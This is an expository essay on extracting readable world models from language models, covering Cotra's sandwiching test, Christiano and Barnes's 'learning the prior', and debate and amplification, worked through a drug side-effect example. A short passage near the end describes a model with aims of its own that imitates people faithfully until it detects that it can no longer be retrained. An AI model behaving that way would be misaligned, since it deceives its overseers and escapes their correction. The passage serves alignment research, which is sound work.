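# Extracting a small explicit world model from a language model by fine-tuning, and testing whether it was learned

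## What it means to extract a small explicit model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Predicting well may depend on regularities in the world that the text reflects but no author wrote down, such as which patients a certain drug makes ill. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, want to extract such a regularity from the network in a form that people can read, check and use. That form could be a page of prose, an equation, a short program, or a much smaller neural network.

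The drug example comes from a 2021 discussion of a research proposal by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A commenter called magfrump asked readers to imagine that the severity of a drug's side effects depends on 15 facts about the person taking it. In the example, a neural network with 5,000 parameters (numbers set during training) turns those facts into a point in a six-dimensional space, and this small network is part of a more general model of how people react to chemicals. Magfrump thought that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would be in a great position to find the small network from what people post on Reddit about their medicines, and that medical science probably could not find it.

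The figures were invented, and the example isn't evidence that GPT-3 had found anything of the kind. It reflected a broader hunch that most skilled occupations are full of problems people can grasp only by intuition, and that the right small calculation would solve these problems far better than anyone can. If so, a system could be much better than humans at one medical task while still being far from surpassing them in ordinary conversation.

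### How small the model is

Suppose that the drug network has a single hidden layer, a row of intermediate units between the 15 inputs and the 6 outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with one further number (a bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$. Each output is then a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a bias of its own:

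$$y = V\,\sigma(Wx + b) + c$$

With 227 hidden units, $W$ has 15 × 227 = 3,405 weights, $b$ has 227 biases, $V$ has 227 × 6 = 1,362 weights and $c$ has 6 biases, for a total of 5,000 parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that it has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. That is 35 million times as many parameters as the drug network has. At two bytes per parameter, the drug network would take up 10 kilobytes and GPT-3 would take up 350 gigabytes.

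If each of the 15 facts had a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 kinds of patient, and a table of six scores for each kind would need 196,608 entries. The network uses 5,000 numbers, which can work only if side effects vary in a fairly regular way from one kind of patient to the next.

The network would still be hard to find. Nothing in next-word training would keep those 5,000 weights together in one part of GPT-3. There is also no single set of weights to look for, since swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the outputs unchanged. The goal of extraction is a model that behaves the right way, whatever its weights are. Reading 5,000 weights, printed over about ten pages, would also not tell a doctor much. She could run the network on a patient, but to learn that the drug is hard on people with weak kidneys, she would have to test the network case by case or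 ask for the rule in words.

### World models, fine-tuning, debate and amplification

A world model is a representation of how some part of the world works that can be used to predict what happens there. The term has no agreed definition, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. She thinks the key to human understanding is a compressed model that a person can run in their head and that captures causes as well as yielding predictions. She describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models of the solar system by the questions they can answer. A look-up table answers a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where it will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where the planets will be tomorrow, but not what would happen if the Sun had five percent more mass. Answering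 that question requires a simulator that computes gravity.

The drug network's place on this scale is unclear. It is more than a table, because it gives an answer for any combination of the 15 facts, including combinations that no post describes. But if it has captured only which things tend to occur together, and not causes, its answer may be wrong when a doctor changes one of the facts, for example by taking the patient off a second medicine.

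A world model is implicit when it exists only in a network's weights and in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. It becomes explicit once it exists as text, equations, a program or a small network that people can inspect and run. Li and colleagues trained a language model on randomly generated games of Othello and found that it formed an internal representation of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, later looked for a similar representation in a model trained on real chess games. Board games are easier to study this way because everyone knows beforehand what a board looks like, whereas nobody knows which 15 facts matter for the drug.

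Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a narrower set of examples or rewards. A developer can collect questions with good answers and adjust the model's weights until it produces similar ones. The developer can also have people compare pairs of the model's answers, train a second network to predict their preferences, and reward the language model for answers that the second network scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues used the second method in 2020 to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than those the posters had written themselves, though pushing too hard for a high score made them repetitive and sometimes offensive. Both methods need somebody who can recognise a good answer. Most people can recognise a good summary, but nobody can recognise at sight a good rule about side effects that medicine has missed.

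Debate is one way to help a judge who knows less than the model. Two copies of the model argue for opposing answers, and a person, or a model of a person, picks the winner. One copy might defend the claim that weak kidneys make the drug's side effects worse while the other attacks it. The judge then only has to settle the narrow point they still disagree on, such as whether a certain trial found what the first copy claims. The hope is that false claims are harder than true ones to defend against a good opponent.

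Amplification instead breaks the question into parts. A person who can't assess a whole theory of side effects asks one copy of the model what the drug does in the liver, asks another which people in a batch of posts were taking a second medicine, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to give the person's final answer directly, and the process can start again with the better model. Amplification works only to the extent that the question splits into parts that someone can answer without considering the whole question. Paul Christiano's proposal for learning the prior, which searches for a background text that people find plausible and that lets them predict the data, can use either method.

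### Three things that "recovered" can mean

Suppose the fine-tuned language model prints a rule for the drug's side effects. A researcher who reports that she has recovered the small model could mean that the rule is true of the world, so that it gives the right severity for real patients, including when a doctor changes one of the 15 facts. She could mean that the rule is faithful to the language model, so that the language model relies on the same rule when it produces text about the drug. Or she could mean only that the rule is predictive, so that it fits the available data, which here is the severity people report in their posts.

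A rule can be true without being faithful or predictive. Suppose the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, so weak kidneys make its effects worse, and the language model outputs this rule because it appears in textbooks for similar drugs. The rule helps little in predicting people's posts about their nausea, because they rarely mention their kidneys. When the language model continues such a post, it may use quite different cues, such as how upset the writer sounds.

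A rule can be faithful to the language model but wrong about both the patients and the posts. For example, a language model might confuse a drug that few people write about with a similarly named one that makes people sleepy. Its output about the first drug would then be mostly about drowsiness. An extracted rule of "causes drowsiness, above all in the elderly" would correctly describe the language model's working rule. But it would be wrong about patients, and also about the posts, in which the few people who mentioned the drug complained of nausea. Someone auditing the language model would still want this result, because it exposes the mistake.

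Predictive rules are the easiest to find. Patients who react badly go back to their doctor, so the number of visits predicts severity fairly well. But cancelling the visits would not reduce anyone's nausea, and the language model may not use the count at all. Mitchell describes a similar real case, in which researchers trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. Photographs with a ruler in them more often showed malignant lesions, and the network learned to treat the ruler as a sign of malignancy. The rule "a ruler means malignant" would have been predictive on that data and faithful to the network, but false as a claim about skin lesions.

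Posts about medicines raise the same difficulty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a University of Pennsylvania team used language models to analyze 410,198 Reddit posts on GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic, written between May 2019 and June 2025. The study is a close real counterpart to magfrump's example, though it wasn't extraction, because the team gave the models posts to read and did not ask what they had absorbed in training. The posts mentioned menstrual changes and fluctuations in body temperature. In Penn Engineering's *Penn Researchers Use AI to Surface Unreported GLP-1 Side Effects*, the researchers cautioned that the drugs are not necessarily causing these symptoms, and that they don't yet know whether Reddit reflects users around the world or just the kind of American who posts there. Even a flawless model of those posts would only be a model of what such people report.

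Which sense matters depends on the purpose. For example, a doctor needs the true rule, and an auditor needs the faithful one. Researchers can usually measure only predictiveness directly, so they tend to use it as a proxy for the other two.

### Cotra's question and the sandwiching test

Cotra originally wrote about getting advice from language models rather than extracting explicit models. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better health advice than the people one might otherwise ask on Reddit. But it was trained to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a health question on a forum is whatever a random forum user would have replied. She asked how people who understand less about illness than GPT-3 does could get the best advice it could give, and how they could tell that they had got it.

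Cotra called this line of work aligning narrowly superhuman models. A model counts as narrowly superhuman if it has the potential to be better at one task than some sizeable group of people, such as the crowd workers who rate its answers. She left out systems like AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human, because the rules of Go decide who wins and the training involves no human judgement. Health advice has no equivalent rules for deciding which answer is best. She was looking for cases where the model does poorly because it was trained towards the wrong goal rather than because it lacks ability. By her account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing theorist of AI risk, was cautiously in favour but put more weight on understanding the model's answers. He wanted to know how to extract all the medical knowledge buried in GPT-3 and how to recognise success, which is closer to asking for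 an explicit model than for good advice.

When GPT-3 was new, it was reasonable to guess that it had hidden medical competence, because it was over 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could do tasks for which it had no explicit training after seeing a few examples or none (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that on OpenAI's own test, HealthBench Professional, the later model GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and a version of it for clinicians scored 59.0, while answers that doctors wrote with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. NDTV's *AI Chatbots Mislead In 50% Cases, Struggle With Complex Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports less favorable results from researchers at Mass General Brigham, who tested 21 models. Given all the information, the models reached the right final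 diagnosis in 60 to over 90 percent of cases, but they failed more than 80 percent of the time to list suitable alternative diagnoses.

Cotra's question remains even though models have improved. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three somewhat older models on ten medical scenarios. According to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), the models alone identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Among 1,298 people recruited in Britain, those who used a model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than those who used a search engine or their own experience. Two users described the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model told that person to go to hospital; the other wrote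 of a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a dark room. Users often left out something important, so the models don't account for all of the gap. Adam Mahdi, a co-author, said "the knowledge may be in those bots", but it does not always reach the person asking.

Cotra proposed a test that she called sandwiching. It uses a model that is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another. Researchers first fine-tune the model with demonstrations and feedback from the better group to see how good it can get. They then start over and try to reach the same standard with supervision from the weaker group alone. These non-experts may use any help that doesn't indirectly reintroduce the expertise, such as models that explain technical terms or summarise papers, ways of splitting the problem among many people, and training in how to judge. Finally, the researchers judge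 the result by the experts' standard. One of Cotra's examples was translation between English and French, supervised by people who are fluent in one language and have only a dictionary for the other. In the discussion, the alignment researcher John Wentworth insisted that the experts and any data from them stay out of the non-experts' training process completely, and Cotra replied that she should have stressed this more.

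Wentworth and Cotra disagreed about how hard the test would be to pass. Wentworth compared it to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows roughly what she wants, but even after centuries of practice, such contracts tend to be worse than what an owner trained in law would have drafted. He expected the most impressive-looking results to come from projects that avoid the hard part. Cotra thought people had put too little effort into the problem for anyone to know whether it was easy or very hard. Wentworth's analogy seems fair as a warning, though researchers can consult a thousand copies of a language model or set two of them against each other, which a business owner can't do with her lawyer.

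Sandwiching has a different problem with the drug, because magfrump's side-effect network was supposed to be beyond medical science, so no group of experts could supply the standard. Lay people could still supervise the model on well-studied medicines while pharmacologists checked what it wrote, and a method that passed there would earn some trust. Cotra anticipated this problem for models that outdo every human, and one of her suggestions was to use hindsight, since a good outcome is usually easier to recognise afterwards than to bring about. For the drug, that would mean writing the rule down in advance and then waiting to see how new patients fare. If the rule predicted their outcomes correctly, and continued to do so when doctors changed the relevant facts, we would have good reason to think it true, but the language model might still have been using a different rule.

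## Searching for a written model that people can use to predict

New patients' outcomes can show whether a rule is any good, but somebody has to find the rule first. In 2020, Paul Christiano, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a method for this called learning the prior. Researchers would look for a plausible background text, Z, that lets people predict the cases with known answers. People would then use Z to predict the cases whose answers nobody knows. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him, explained it more simply in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

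### Why not train a network and use it directly?

Christiano starts from two sets of cases. D contains cases with known answers, such as past patients whose side effects are on record, and D* contains cases to be predicted, such as patients a hospital is about to treat. The usual approach is to train a network on D and run it on D*, which works well if the two sets are alike. But many networks fit D, and if the sets differ, the answers on D* depend on which of those networks training produces. Training tends toward some networks over others for technical reasons, such as which weights are smallest or easiest to reach. Christiano calls these tendencies the network's prior, by analogy with what a person expects before seeing any data, and he objects that they look nothing like a sensible person's expectations.

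Some experimental evidence supports the complaint. *New paper shows truthfulness & instruction-following don't generalize by default* (2023) describes GENIES, a benchmark of 15 difficult shifts between training and test questions. The best method for making language models generalise as intended beat a standard, low-compute kind of fine-tuning by only 8 percent, and the two tied on the most extreme shifts. The post attributes this to the many concepts that correlate with truthfulness, because training can't distinguish the one the trainer intended from the others. The models were old, but a better model could also learn an unintended concept wherever its training data fit more than one.

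Christiano wanted the step from D to D* to rest on human judgement instead. This is easy when D is small enough for a person to study. If D* is also small, the person can predict every case in it without a network. If D* is large, the person can predict a random sample of it, and a network trained on those predictions can predict the rest. The network then only has to handle more cases from the pool it was trained on. When D is too large to study, as the Reddit posts in the Penn study would be for any one reader, Z substitutes for having read it.

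Barnes gave another reason in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk. She imagined two debaters arguing over a physics problem. One claims that using conservation of energy is more likely to give the right answer than using forces. His only argument is that it has worked better on the many problems he has tried, and the other debater claims the opposite experience. To settle the matter, they would have to go back through all those problems, and do so again whenever a similar dispute came up. Much knowledge about side effects is probably like this. No chain of reasoning shows that the seventh of magfrump's 15 facts matters, because the evidence is a pattern spread over thousands of patients. Learning the prior would process the data once and produce an object that both debaters could cite.

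### The objective and the procedure

Each candidate Z gets a score:

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z)$$

Prior(Z) is the probability a person would assign to Z before looking at D. Each $x$ is a case in D, and $y$ is its known answer. $P(y \mid x, Z)$ is the probability a person who assumes Z is true would assign to $y$. Researchers look for the Z with the highest score, and Christiano writes this Z as Z*.

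Apart from a constant, the score is the logarithm of the probability of Z given all of D, calculated with Bayes' rule. It relies on the assumption that a person who has accepted Z learns nothing more about one case from the answer to another. This makes the work manageable because people only have to think about one case at a time.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Researchers show people candidate texts and ask how plausible they are. Few people can put a number on a page of text, so they compare two candidates and choose the likelier one. A model learns to imitate these judgements.
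2. Researchers show people a case from D along with a candidate Z and ask how likely each answer would be if Z were true. A second model learns to imitate these predictions.
3. Researchers search for the Z with the highest score, using the two models in place of people. As the search reaches new kinds of text, they collect fresh human judgements about those texts and retrain both models.
4. People use Z* to answer a random sample of the cases in D*.
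5. A final model learns to imitate those answers and then handles the rest of D*.

The second model is trained only to imitate what people would predict when given Z, and is never rewarded for matching the true answers in D. If it were, it could learn the facts about D itself, and an empty Z would score as well as a good one, so the restriction is needed to get the knowledge into the text.

Christiano also wanted Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for the number of people that one infected person infects. The first term of the score then becomes a penalty for how far the beliefs in Z depart from the person's prior beliefs. Barnes told AXRP that the aim was a whole distribution of beliefs rather than a single best guess. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), which examines the proposal closely, found it difficult to see how the scheme as written could produce anything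 except a best guess. The difference would matter for a drug with little data, because a doctor would want to know whether the rule about kidneys was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes explains the scheme with photographs of dogs. The people labelling the photographs know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and nobody has written a guide. They have D, a set of photographs already labelled with the breeds. Every husky in D happens to be standing on snow, but some of the huskies in D* are on grass. Z is a guidebook for the labellers. It might describe a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or instruct them to write "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is white.

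Suppose people give the first description a prior of 0.2 and the second a prior of 0.001. Suppose also that D has 50 photographs of huskies on snow, and that a labeller using either guidebook would give the right label a probability of 0.95 for each photograph. These figures and the extra photographs in the last two rows of the table are invented.

| | Wolf-like dog | White lower half |
|---|---|---|
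| Log of the prior | −1.61 | −6.91 |
| 50 huskies on snow | −2.56 | −2.56 |
| **Score on D** | **−4.17** | **−9.47** |
| Score if D also had one husky on grass | −4.23 | −12.47 |
| Score if D instead had two contrary photographs | −10.17 | −9.58 |

The scores on D differ by 5.30, which is the logarithm of 200, the ratio of the two priors. The snowy photographs add the same amount to both scores, so even five million of them would not change the difference. The choice between the guidebooks therefore depends on the human prior. For a husky on grass in D*, labellers with the first guidebook give "husky" a probability of 0.95, whereas with the second they would have given it 0.05. If one such photograph had been in D with its correct label, it would have multiplied the odds in favour of the first guidebook by 0.95/0.05 = 19, from 200 to 1 to 3,800 to 1.

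People's priors can be wrong. Perhaps whoever labelled D was using "husky" as a tag for winter pictures. A contrary photograph would then show a wolf-like dog on grass with some other label. The first guidebook gives that label a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.95, so each such photograph shifts the odds by a factor of 19 towards the white lower half. If the prior favoured the wolf-like dog by 200 to 1, the wolf-like dog is still ahead by about 10.5 to 1 after one photograph, but after two the white lower half is ahead by about 1.8 to 1. Eight such photographs would overturn even a prior of a billion to 1.

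So bad priors do little harm if D contains the cases that would correct them. But the method is meant for situations where D lacks those cases, and there any error in the prior carries over to D*. This seems fine for dogs, since most people have sound general ideas about what makes an animal the kind of animal it is. It is more of a worry in medicine, where most people would find a link between doctor's visits and severe side effects plausible, but the link would fail if a clinic started seeing every patient once a month. The labellers would have to judge whether the rule would still hold after such a change, as well as whether it sounds reasonable now.

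### Why people have to make the predictions

Training a network to predict the answers and print an explanation with each one would be simpler, but it would not do the same job. Researchers could reward correct answers and penalise explanations that sound fishy, but nothing would tie the explanation to how the network reaches its answers. The network could label the photographs by their snow while printing a sentence about wolf-like dogs. It would get full marks for both its answers and its explanations on D, then fail on the huskies in the grass, and researchers could not have predicted that failure from the explanation.

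In learning the prior, people make the predictions, and Z's score depends on how good those predictions are. A guidebook that left out whatever makes the labels predictable would score badly, because the labellers would get D wrong. The knowledge therefore has to be in the text, and the labellers apply it to D* as they would apply any instruction they understand.

The scheme gives up on one of the three senses of recovering a model, faithfulness to a language model, because it never checks whether a network uses the rule written in Z. The hope is that a text that is both predictive and plausible will usually be true.

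Barnes described a loophole to AXRP. One possible Z is the instruction to copy the output of a big neural network trained on D. People following it would get nearly everything in D right, but on D* they would again be trusting a network whose reasons they don't know. Barnes relies on the human prior to give this Z a low probability, which looks hard when D is large. Suppose D has 10,000 photographs, and that people put 0.99 on the right label each time if they copy the network and 0.95 if they use the written guidebook. Copying then has a log score only 0.041 higher per photograph, but 412 higher over all of D. To keep the guidebook ahead, people would have to find "trust the network" less plausible by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁹. Nobody distrusts networks that much, so a large D overrides the prior whether the prior is mistaken or sound.

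Forbidding any Z of this kind would mean accepting worse predictions than an ordinary network gives. Christiano wanted a method that could compete with ordinary networks, because otherwise people would keep using those. Barnes hoped that if the network contains any structure that could be shown to people, a Z that shows it will beat one that treats the network as a black box. On the figures above, that requires showing the structure with almost no loss of accuracy.

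### What kind of object Z could be

The simplest Z is a few pages of text. Christiano suggested that it might contain some explicit models for extrapolating trends, a few background assumptions and estimates of the important quantities. People can read such a text, dispute it and correct it. Barnes sees three problems with relying on text alone. It may be very long, with most of it irrelevant to the case at hand. It's also hard to improve automatically, because training a network relies on making small, helpful changes to its weights, and a word can't be changed by a small amount. She thinks the biggest problem is that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at any reasonable length. Her example is a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to calculate where the edges are, pixel by pixel. What AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for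 predicting the shapes of proteins, has learned would probably be even harder to write down.

Barnes's alternative is a neural network with notes attached. The notes might identify neuron 327 as a detector of dog ears and the final neuron as indicating a husky. The blind labeller could then run the network and see that the detectors for pointed ears, tail and fluffy coat had responded, without needing to know how a detector finds an edge. The written part could be much shorter, and the search could start from a network already trained on D. For the drug, such a Z might be the 5,000-parameter network with labels on the hidden units that mean something to a doctor, such as one that responds to the combination of weak kidneys and old age.

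The labels might be wrong, however. Barnes argued in the interview that calling a boat detector an ear detector would lead the labellers to wrong answers, so the mistake would show up in the score. That is only true if the labellers use that label. If they just run the network and read off the last neuron, the notes on all the others could be nonsense without affecting the predictions. Barnes acknowledges a version of this problem in the post. Somebody could label a snow detector "husky detector", and the label would do just as well on D, so the prior has to penalise the mistake. A person who noticed that the supposed husky detector took nothing from the ears, tail or coat would find the labelling suspicious and give it a low probability, but it is unclear whether anyone could notice this in a network with billions of weights.

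*ALMANACS* (2023) offers related evidence that useful notes are difficult to produce. It scored explanations of language models by whether they helped a reader, played by GPT-4, predict how the model would answer in new situations. None of the explanation methods it tested was consistently better than no explanation. Explanations that the researchers knew to be correct did help, so the test could detect a good one. Barnes's test also judges an explanation by whether somebody can predict with it, but there the reader predicts the world rather than a language model. The *ALMANACS* result also covers only the methods of 2023.

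Christiano himself wanted a second model to produce pieces of Z on request, without anyone ever writing it out in full. In the crudest version, the model would take a number *i* and return the *i*-th word of a text trillions of words long. He doubted that such a flat text would work and preferred a tree, in which each complicated claim breaks down into simpler ones, step by step, until a person can read the result. Debate or amplification would help people find the branches relevant to their case. Researchers would search over short lists of numbers that no one can interpret, each of which makes the second model produce a different Z.

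Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, also assumed in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) that Z would have to be a network that generates statements. He had written most of these notes in January 2021. He wanted each statement to come with a probability and people to be able to ask follow-up questions, such as what the network means by "fluffy".

### How large Z has to be

Christiano at first imagined Z as a text much larger than the network that would otherwise learn from D, and a second model would compress that text. About a year later, in a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he wrote that he had mostly moved away from this view and now thought Z* would have to "reflect something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", meaning the network produced by ordinary training on D. He expected Z* to be about as large as that network's weights. The weights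 already condense everything useful in D, and Z only has to be as useful for prediction as they are.

For a general language model this is still enormous. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, and that much plain English text would fill about 117 million pages of 3,000 characters. Reading them at two minutes a page would take almost four million hours. Christiano set this difficulty aside for the time being and asked whether the scheme could work for someone with enough time to study all of Z. If it could, he expected that extending it to people with less time would be straightforward.

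Z can't be small if it has to hold everything a general language model knows, but it might be if it only has to capture a single regularity. Z only needs to contain what D adds to people's existing knowledge, and readers of a text about side effects already know English, anatomy and arithmetic. If D is about one drug, Z may only have to compete with the small network in magfrump's example, and a Z of similar size would be a short document.

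That depends on whether small networks are the best predictors of side effects. Perhaps the tone of a post, the writer's job and thousands of other faint cues each improve the prediction a little. A large language model that used all of them would then predict better than any ten-page Z, and over enough patients the instruction to copy the language model would score higher, by the same calculation as before. A doctor might happily accept slightly worse predictions from a rule she can read, but that would not meet Christiano's aim, which was for people to have access to whatever an unaligned system would know.

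### Judging the whole of Z at once

Using Z on one photograph may require only the paragraph about dogs of roughly that kind, but the prior concerns all of Z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the prior as the more serious problem.

One objection is that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple claims, which is much of the reason for doing science. But scientists also rely on priors, because infinitely many theories fit any set of observations and scientists choose among them partly by how simple and reasonable they seem. People can also compare two texts, or judge whether an edit makes a text more or less believable, instead of assigning probabilities directly. Defenders add that if people with good assistance came to think a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. In practice, they would first need a way to find out that it was better.

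The more specific objection is about combining many claims. If Z consists of 1,000 unrelated statements, each 99 percent likely, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.00004. That is tolerable, because each statement lowers the log score by only 0.01, which a slight improvement in the predictions can offset. The main problem, as Irving explains, is that the statements in Z will usually be related.

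He considers four sentences that describe a husky as a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog in slightly different words, and a fifth that says tomatoes are usually red. If each sentence is 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all four husky sentences are true is still about 0.9, because they are true or false together. Adding the tomato sentence lowers this to about 0.8. Treating the four husky sentences as independent would instead give 0.66. With a hundred such paraphrases, it would give 0.00003, though the right answer would still be about 0.9.

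Putting paraphrases into groups and counting each group once may not solve the problem, as Irving's example shows. A network that generates sentences can usually move from one sentence to another in tiny steps, so a long chain would lead from huskies to tomatoes, with each sentence closely related to its neighbours. The chain has no natural place to divide one group from the next. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Bowman and colleagues had produced chains like this with a sentence-generating network, though less tidy ones. In one of them, "i can't do it" came right before "i can do it". A Z without probabilities that contained both would contradict itself, and its prior would be zero.

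People deal with complicated bodies of information by considering a few statements at a time. Irving therefore hoped that one could work out the probability of all of Z from the probabilities of small groups of at most *n* statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this doesn't always work. The statements that a roll is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4 each have a probability of one half. Any two are true together with a probability of one quarter, and so are all three, since a roll of 1 satisfies them all. If the third statement is instead "2 or 3", every single statement and every pair has the same probability as before, but the three can't all be true. A dishonest debater could therefore show a judge accurate probabilities for the pairs and claim whichever probability for the whole set suited him.

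The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought ordinary debate might be enough. Suppose one debater claims that Z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the other claims 10⁻²⁴. They find which half of Z they disagree about, then split that half, and continue until they are arguing over a single sentence. Irving replied that this seemed to assume the judge could assess the last sentence by looking at no more than one other. If the sentence depends on a great many others, the judge faces the original problem again. Shah thought debate had this difficulty on any large question. He also warned that if the assumption were only roughly true, a sufficiently capable system would eventually find an argument that exploited the cases where it failed.

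Irving disagreed with this last point, drawing an analogy to computer arithmetic. Computers round numbers, but in a well-designed calculation the resulting error stays within a known limit, and no one, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it. The gap in the *n*-statement assumption might have a similar limit, which a safety margin could then cover. That seems a reasonable hope, but nobody in the exchange could state the assumption precisely, let alone find the limit. One answer Irving said he might accept was that learning the prior doesn't work.

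Even so, judging the whole can reveal inconsistencies that judging the parts would miss. A Z could give a probability of 0.3 to each of ten mutually exclusive causes of a patient's nausea. A judge who looked at only one or two of these figures would have no complaint, but the ten add up to 3, and the total can't exceed 1. Irving thought that a working version of the scheme would have to estimate such totals and would therefore catch the inconsistency. He borrowed another example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. A system that answers the two questions on separate occasions could recommend both, and someone who read only one of the answers wouldn't notice the contradiction.

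### Finding Z and trusting the final model

Even with a perfect judge of plausibility, somebody would still have to find a good Z. Christiano worried that this might be much harder than training a network on D, and that predicting what people would say given any Z might be much harder than predicting what they would say without one. He suggested having people propose and modify candidate texts, training a model to imitate how they explore, and searching only among the texts this model would produce. The model that predicts what people would say given Z would also only need to be accurate for texts close to the current best one. Christiano was fairly optimistic about solving such problems unless they turned out to be impossible. Barnes told AXRP that nobody had yet come up with a version that looked workable, although the general direction seemed right to her.

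Language models can now write and revise candidate theories, so a search over texts no longer has to begin with random edits or a large team of human contributors. This should help most with a Z of a few pages, but does little for one as large as a network.

The last step of the procedure also relies on a neural network, and training cannot rule out rare failures. Suppose the final model learns from *N* human answers and then answers 10*N* further questions from the same pool. If it gave a catastrophic answer at random to one in 10*N* questions on average, it would have about a 90 percent chance of giving none in training and a 63 percent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano accepted this and regarded rare failures as a separate problem. He thought the scheme achieved something more basic, because without it people could not tell good answers to these questions from bad ones even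 on average. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a greater risk, because real questions don't come from one unchanging pool, and a model might pick up on the date or on signs that nobody can retrain it any longer. A system with aims of its own could imitate people faithfully until it detected such a change.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* has a section titled "Is it time to give up?" If Christiano and Irving are right that Z will end up resembling the network's weights, searching for Z starts to look like a roundabout way of doing Microscope AI, in which people study a trained network's internals and use what they learn instead of running it. It might be better to work on Microscope AI directly. The work leaves the question undecided, partly because the problems with judging Z seemed more fundamental the longer its author thought about them. Irving agreed in a comment and argued that if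 part of what a network has learned is statistical, any tool that explains it to people will also need some simplifying assumption.

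## Using debate and amplification to judge the written model

If Z ends up as large as a neural network, nobody will be able to read it. Christiano proposed having two models argue over a question such as "What side effects should this patient expect, if everything in Z is true?", with each quoting only the few passages of Z that support its answer. A person could then judge the argument while understanding almost nothing else in Z.

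### Settling one case from a large Z

Suppose Z has 1,000 rules about a drug, arranged as a tree. The tree has ten chapters, with headings such as "kidneys" and "other medicines", and each chapter has ten sections of ten rules. A patient has weak kidneys, and the debaters disagree about whether Z predicts severe nausea for her. The first debater points to the chapter on kidneys, then to its section on slow clearance, then to a rule that nausea is severe when the drug stays in the blood for more than two days. At each level, the judge reads the ten entries the debater chose from, and can see whether a neighbouring heading would have been more relevant. The judge reads 30 of the tree's 1,110 lines in total.

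The second debater may reply with an exception from another chapter, for instance that slow clearance is harmless at low doses. The judge has already read the chapter headings, so they need to read only 20 more lines to follow this reply.

At half a minute per rule, a judge could read all 1,000 rules in a long day, so the tree is convenient at this size but not necessary. It becomes more useful as Z grows, because the number of headings the judge must read grows slowly. A million rules would need six levels and 60 headings, and a Z as large as GPT-3's weights would need nine levels and 90 headings.

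The tree can also help when every rule matters a little, though this is less obvious. Suppose each of the 1,000 rules raises or lowers a severity score by a few points, and one debater claims a total of 40 and the other 25. The judge can ask both for their ten chapter subtotals, check that these add up to the claimed totals, and pick a chapter where the debaters differ. Two more rounds of this narrow the disagreement to a single rule, which the judge can read. This works because an honest debater can calculate every subtotal and so identify its opponent's wrong figures.

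Amplification works up the same tree from the bottom. A person answers questions about single sections of ten rules, and a model learns to imitate those answers. The person then answers questions about a chapter by asking that model about each section, and a second model learns to imitate the result. A third round covers the whole of Z. Amplification needs reliable answers from all the branches, whereas debate follows only the disputed path for each question. If the first model makes a mistake about a section, the mistake carries over into every later answer that relies on it.

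In a much more modest early attempt to amplify GPT-3 by prompting, from 2020, a user of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, asked it how to sum a list of numbers recursively, by removing one item and adding it to the sum of the rest. With some coaxing, GPT-3 described the two steps. The user then ran two separate conversations, one in which GPT-3 returned the first item of the list and one in which it kept the running total. Together they summed a list, though the user had to ask again twice when GPT-3 gave no answer, and GPT-3 struggled with larger additions. Someone else who pasted in the opening question got only the advice to use "recursive_sum()", and another reader suspected that people tend to share the demonstrations that best hide how much of the work the human is doing. The exercise showed that copies of a model could divide a task, but it produced no knowledge that the user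 lacked, since the user already knew the algorithm.

### Why debaters would still need Z

The debaters could instead argue about the patient directly from the data, without Z. Like Barnes's physics debaters, they would have to go back through the data for every dispute. Barnes told a reader of her post that some branches of such a debate would be as large as the whole training dataset. She therefore thought Z would let debate answer questions that would otherwise be impractical to answer.

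At a minute per post, a person would need about 6,800 hours to go through the Penn team's 410,198 Reddit posts once, and a debate about a single patient could raise several disputes that each required a full pass. Barnes saw two other options, neither of them attractive. People could refuse to trust any answer that depends on patterns in the data, or they could trust such answers and hope they are right.

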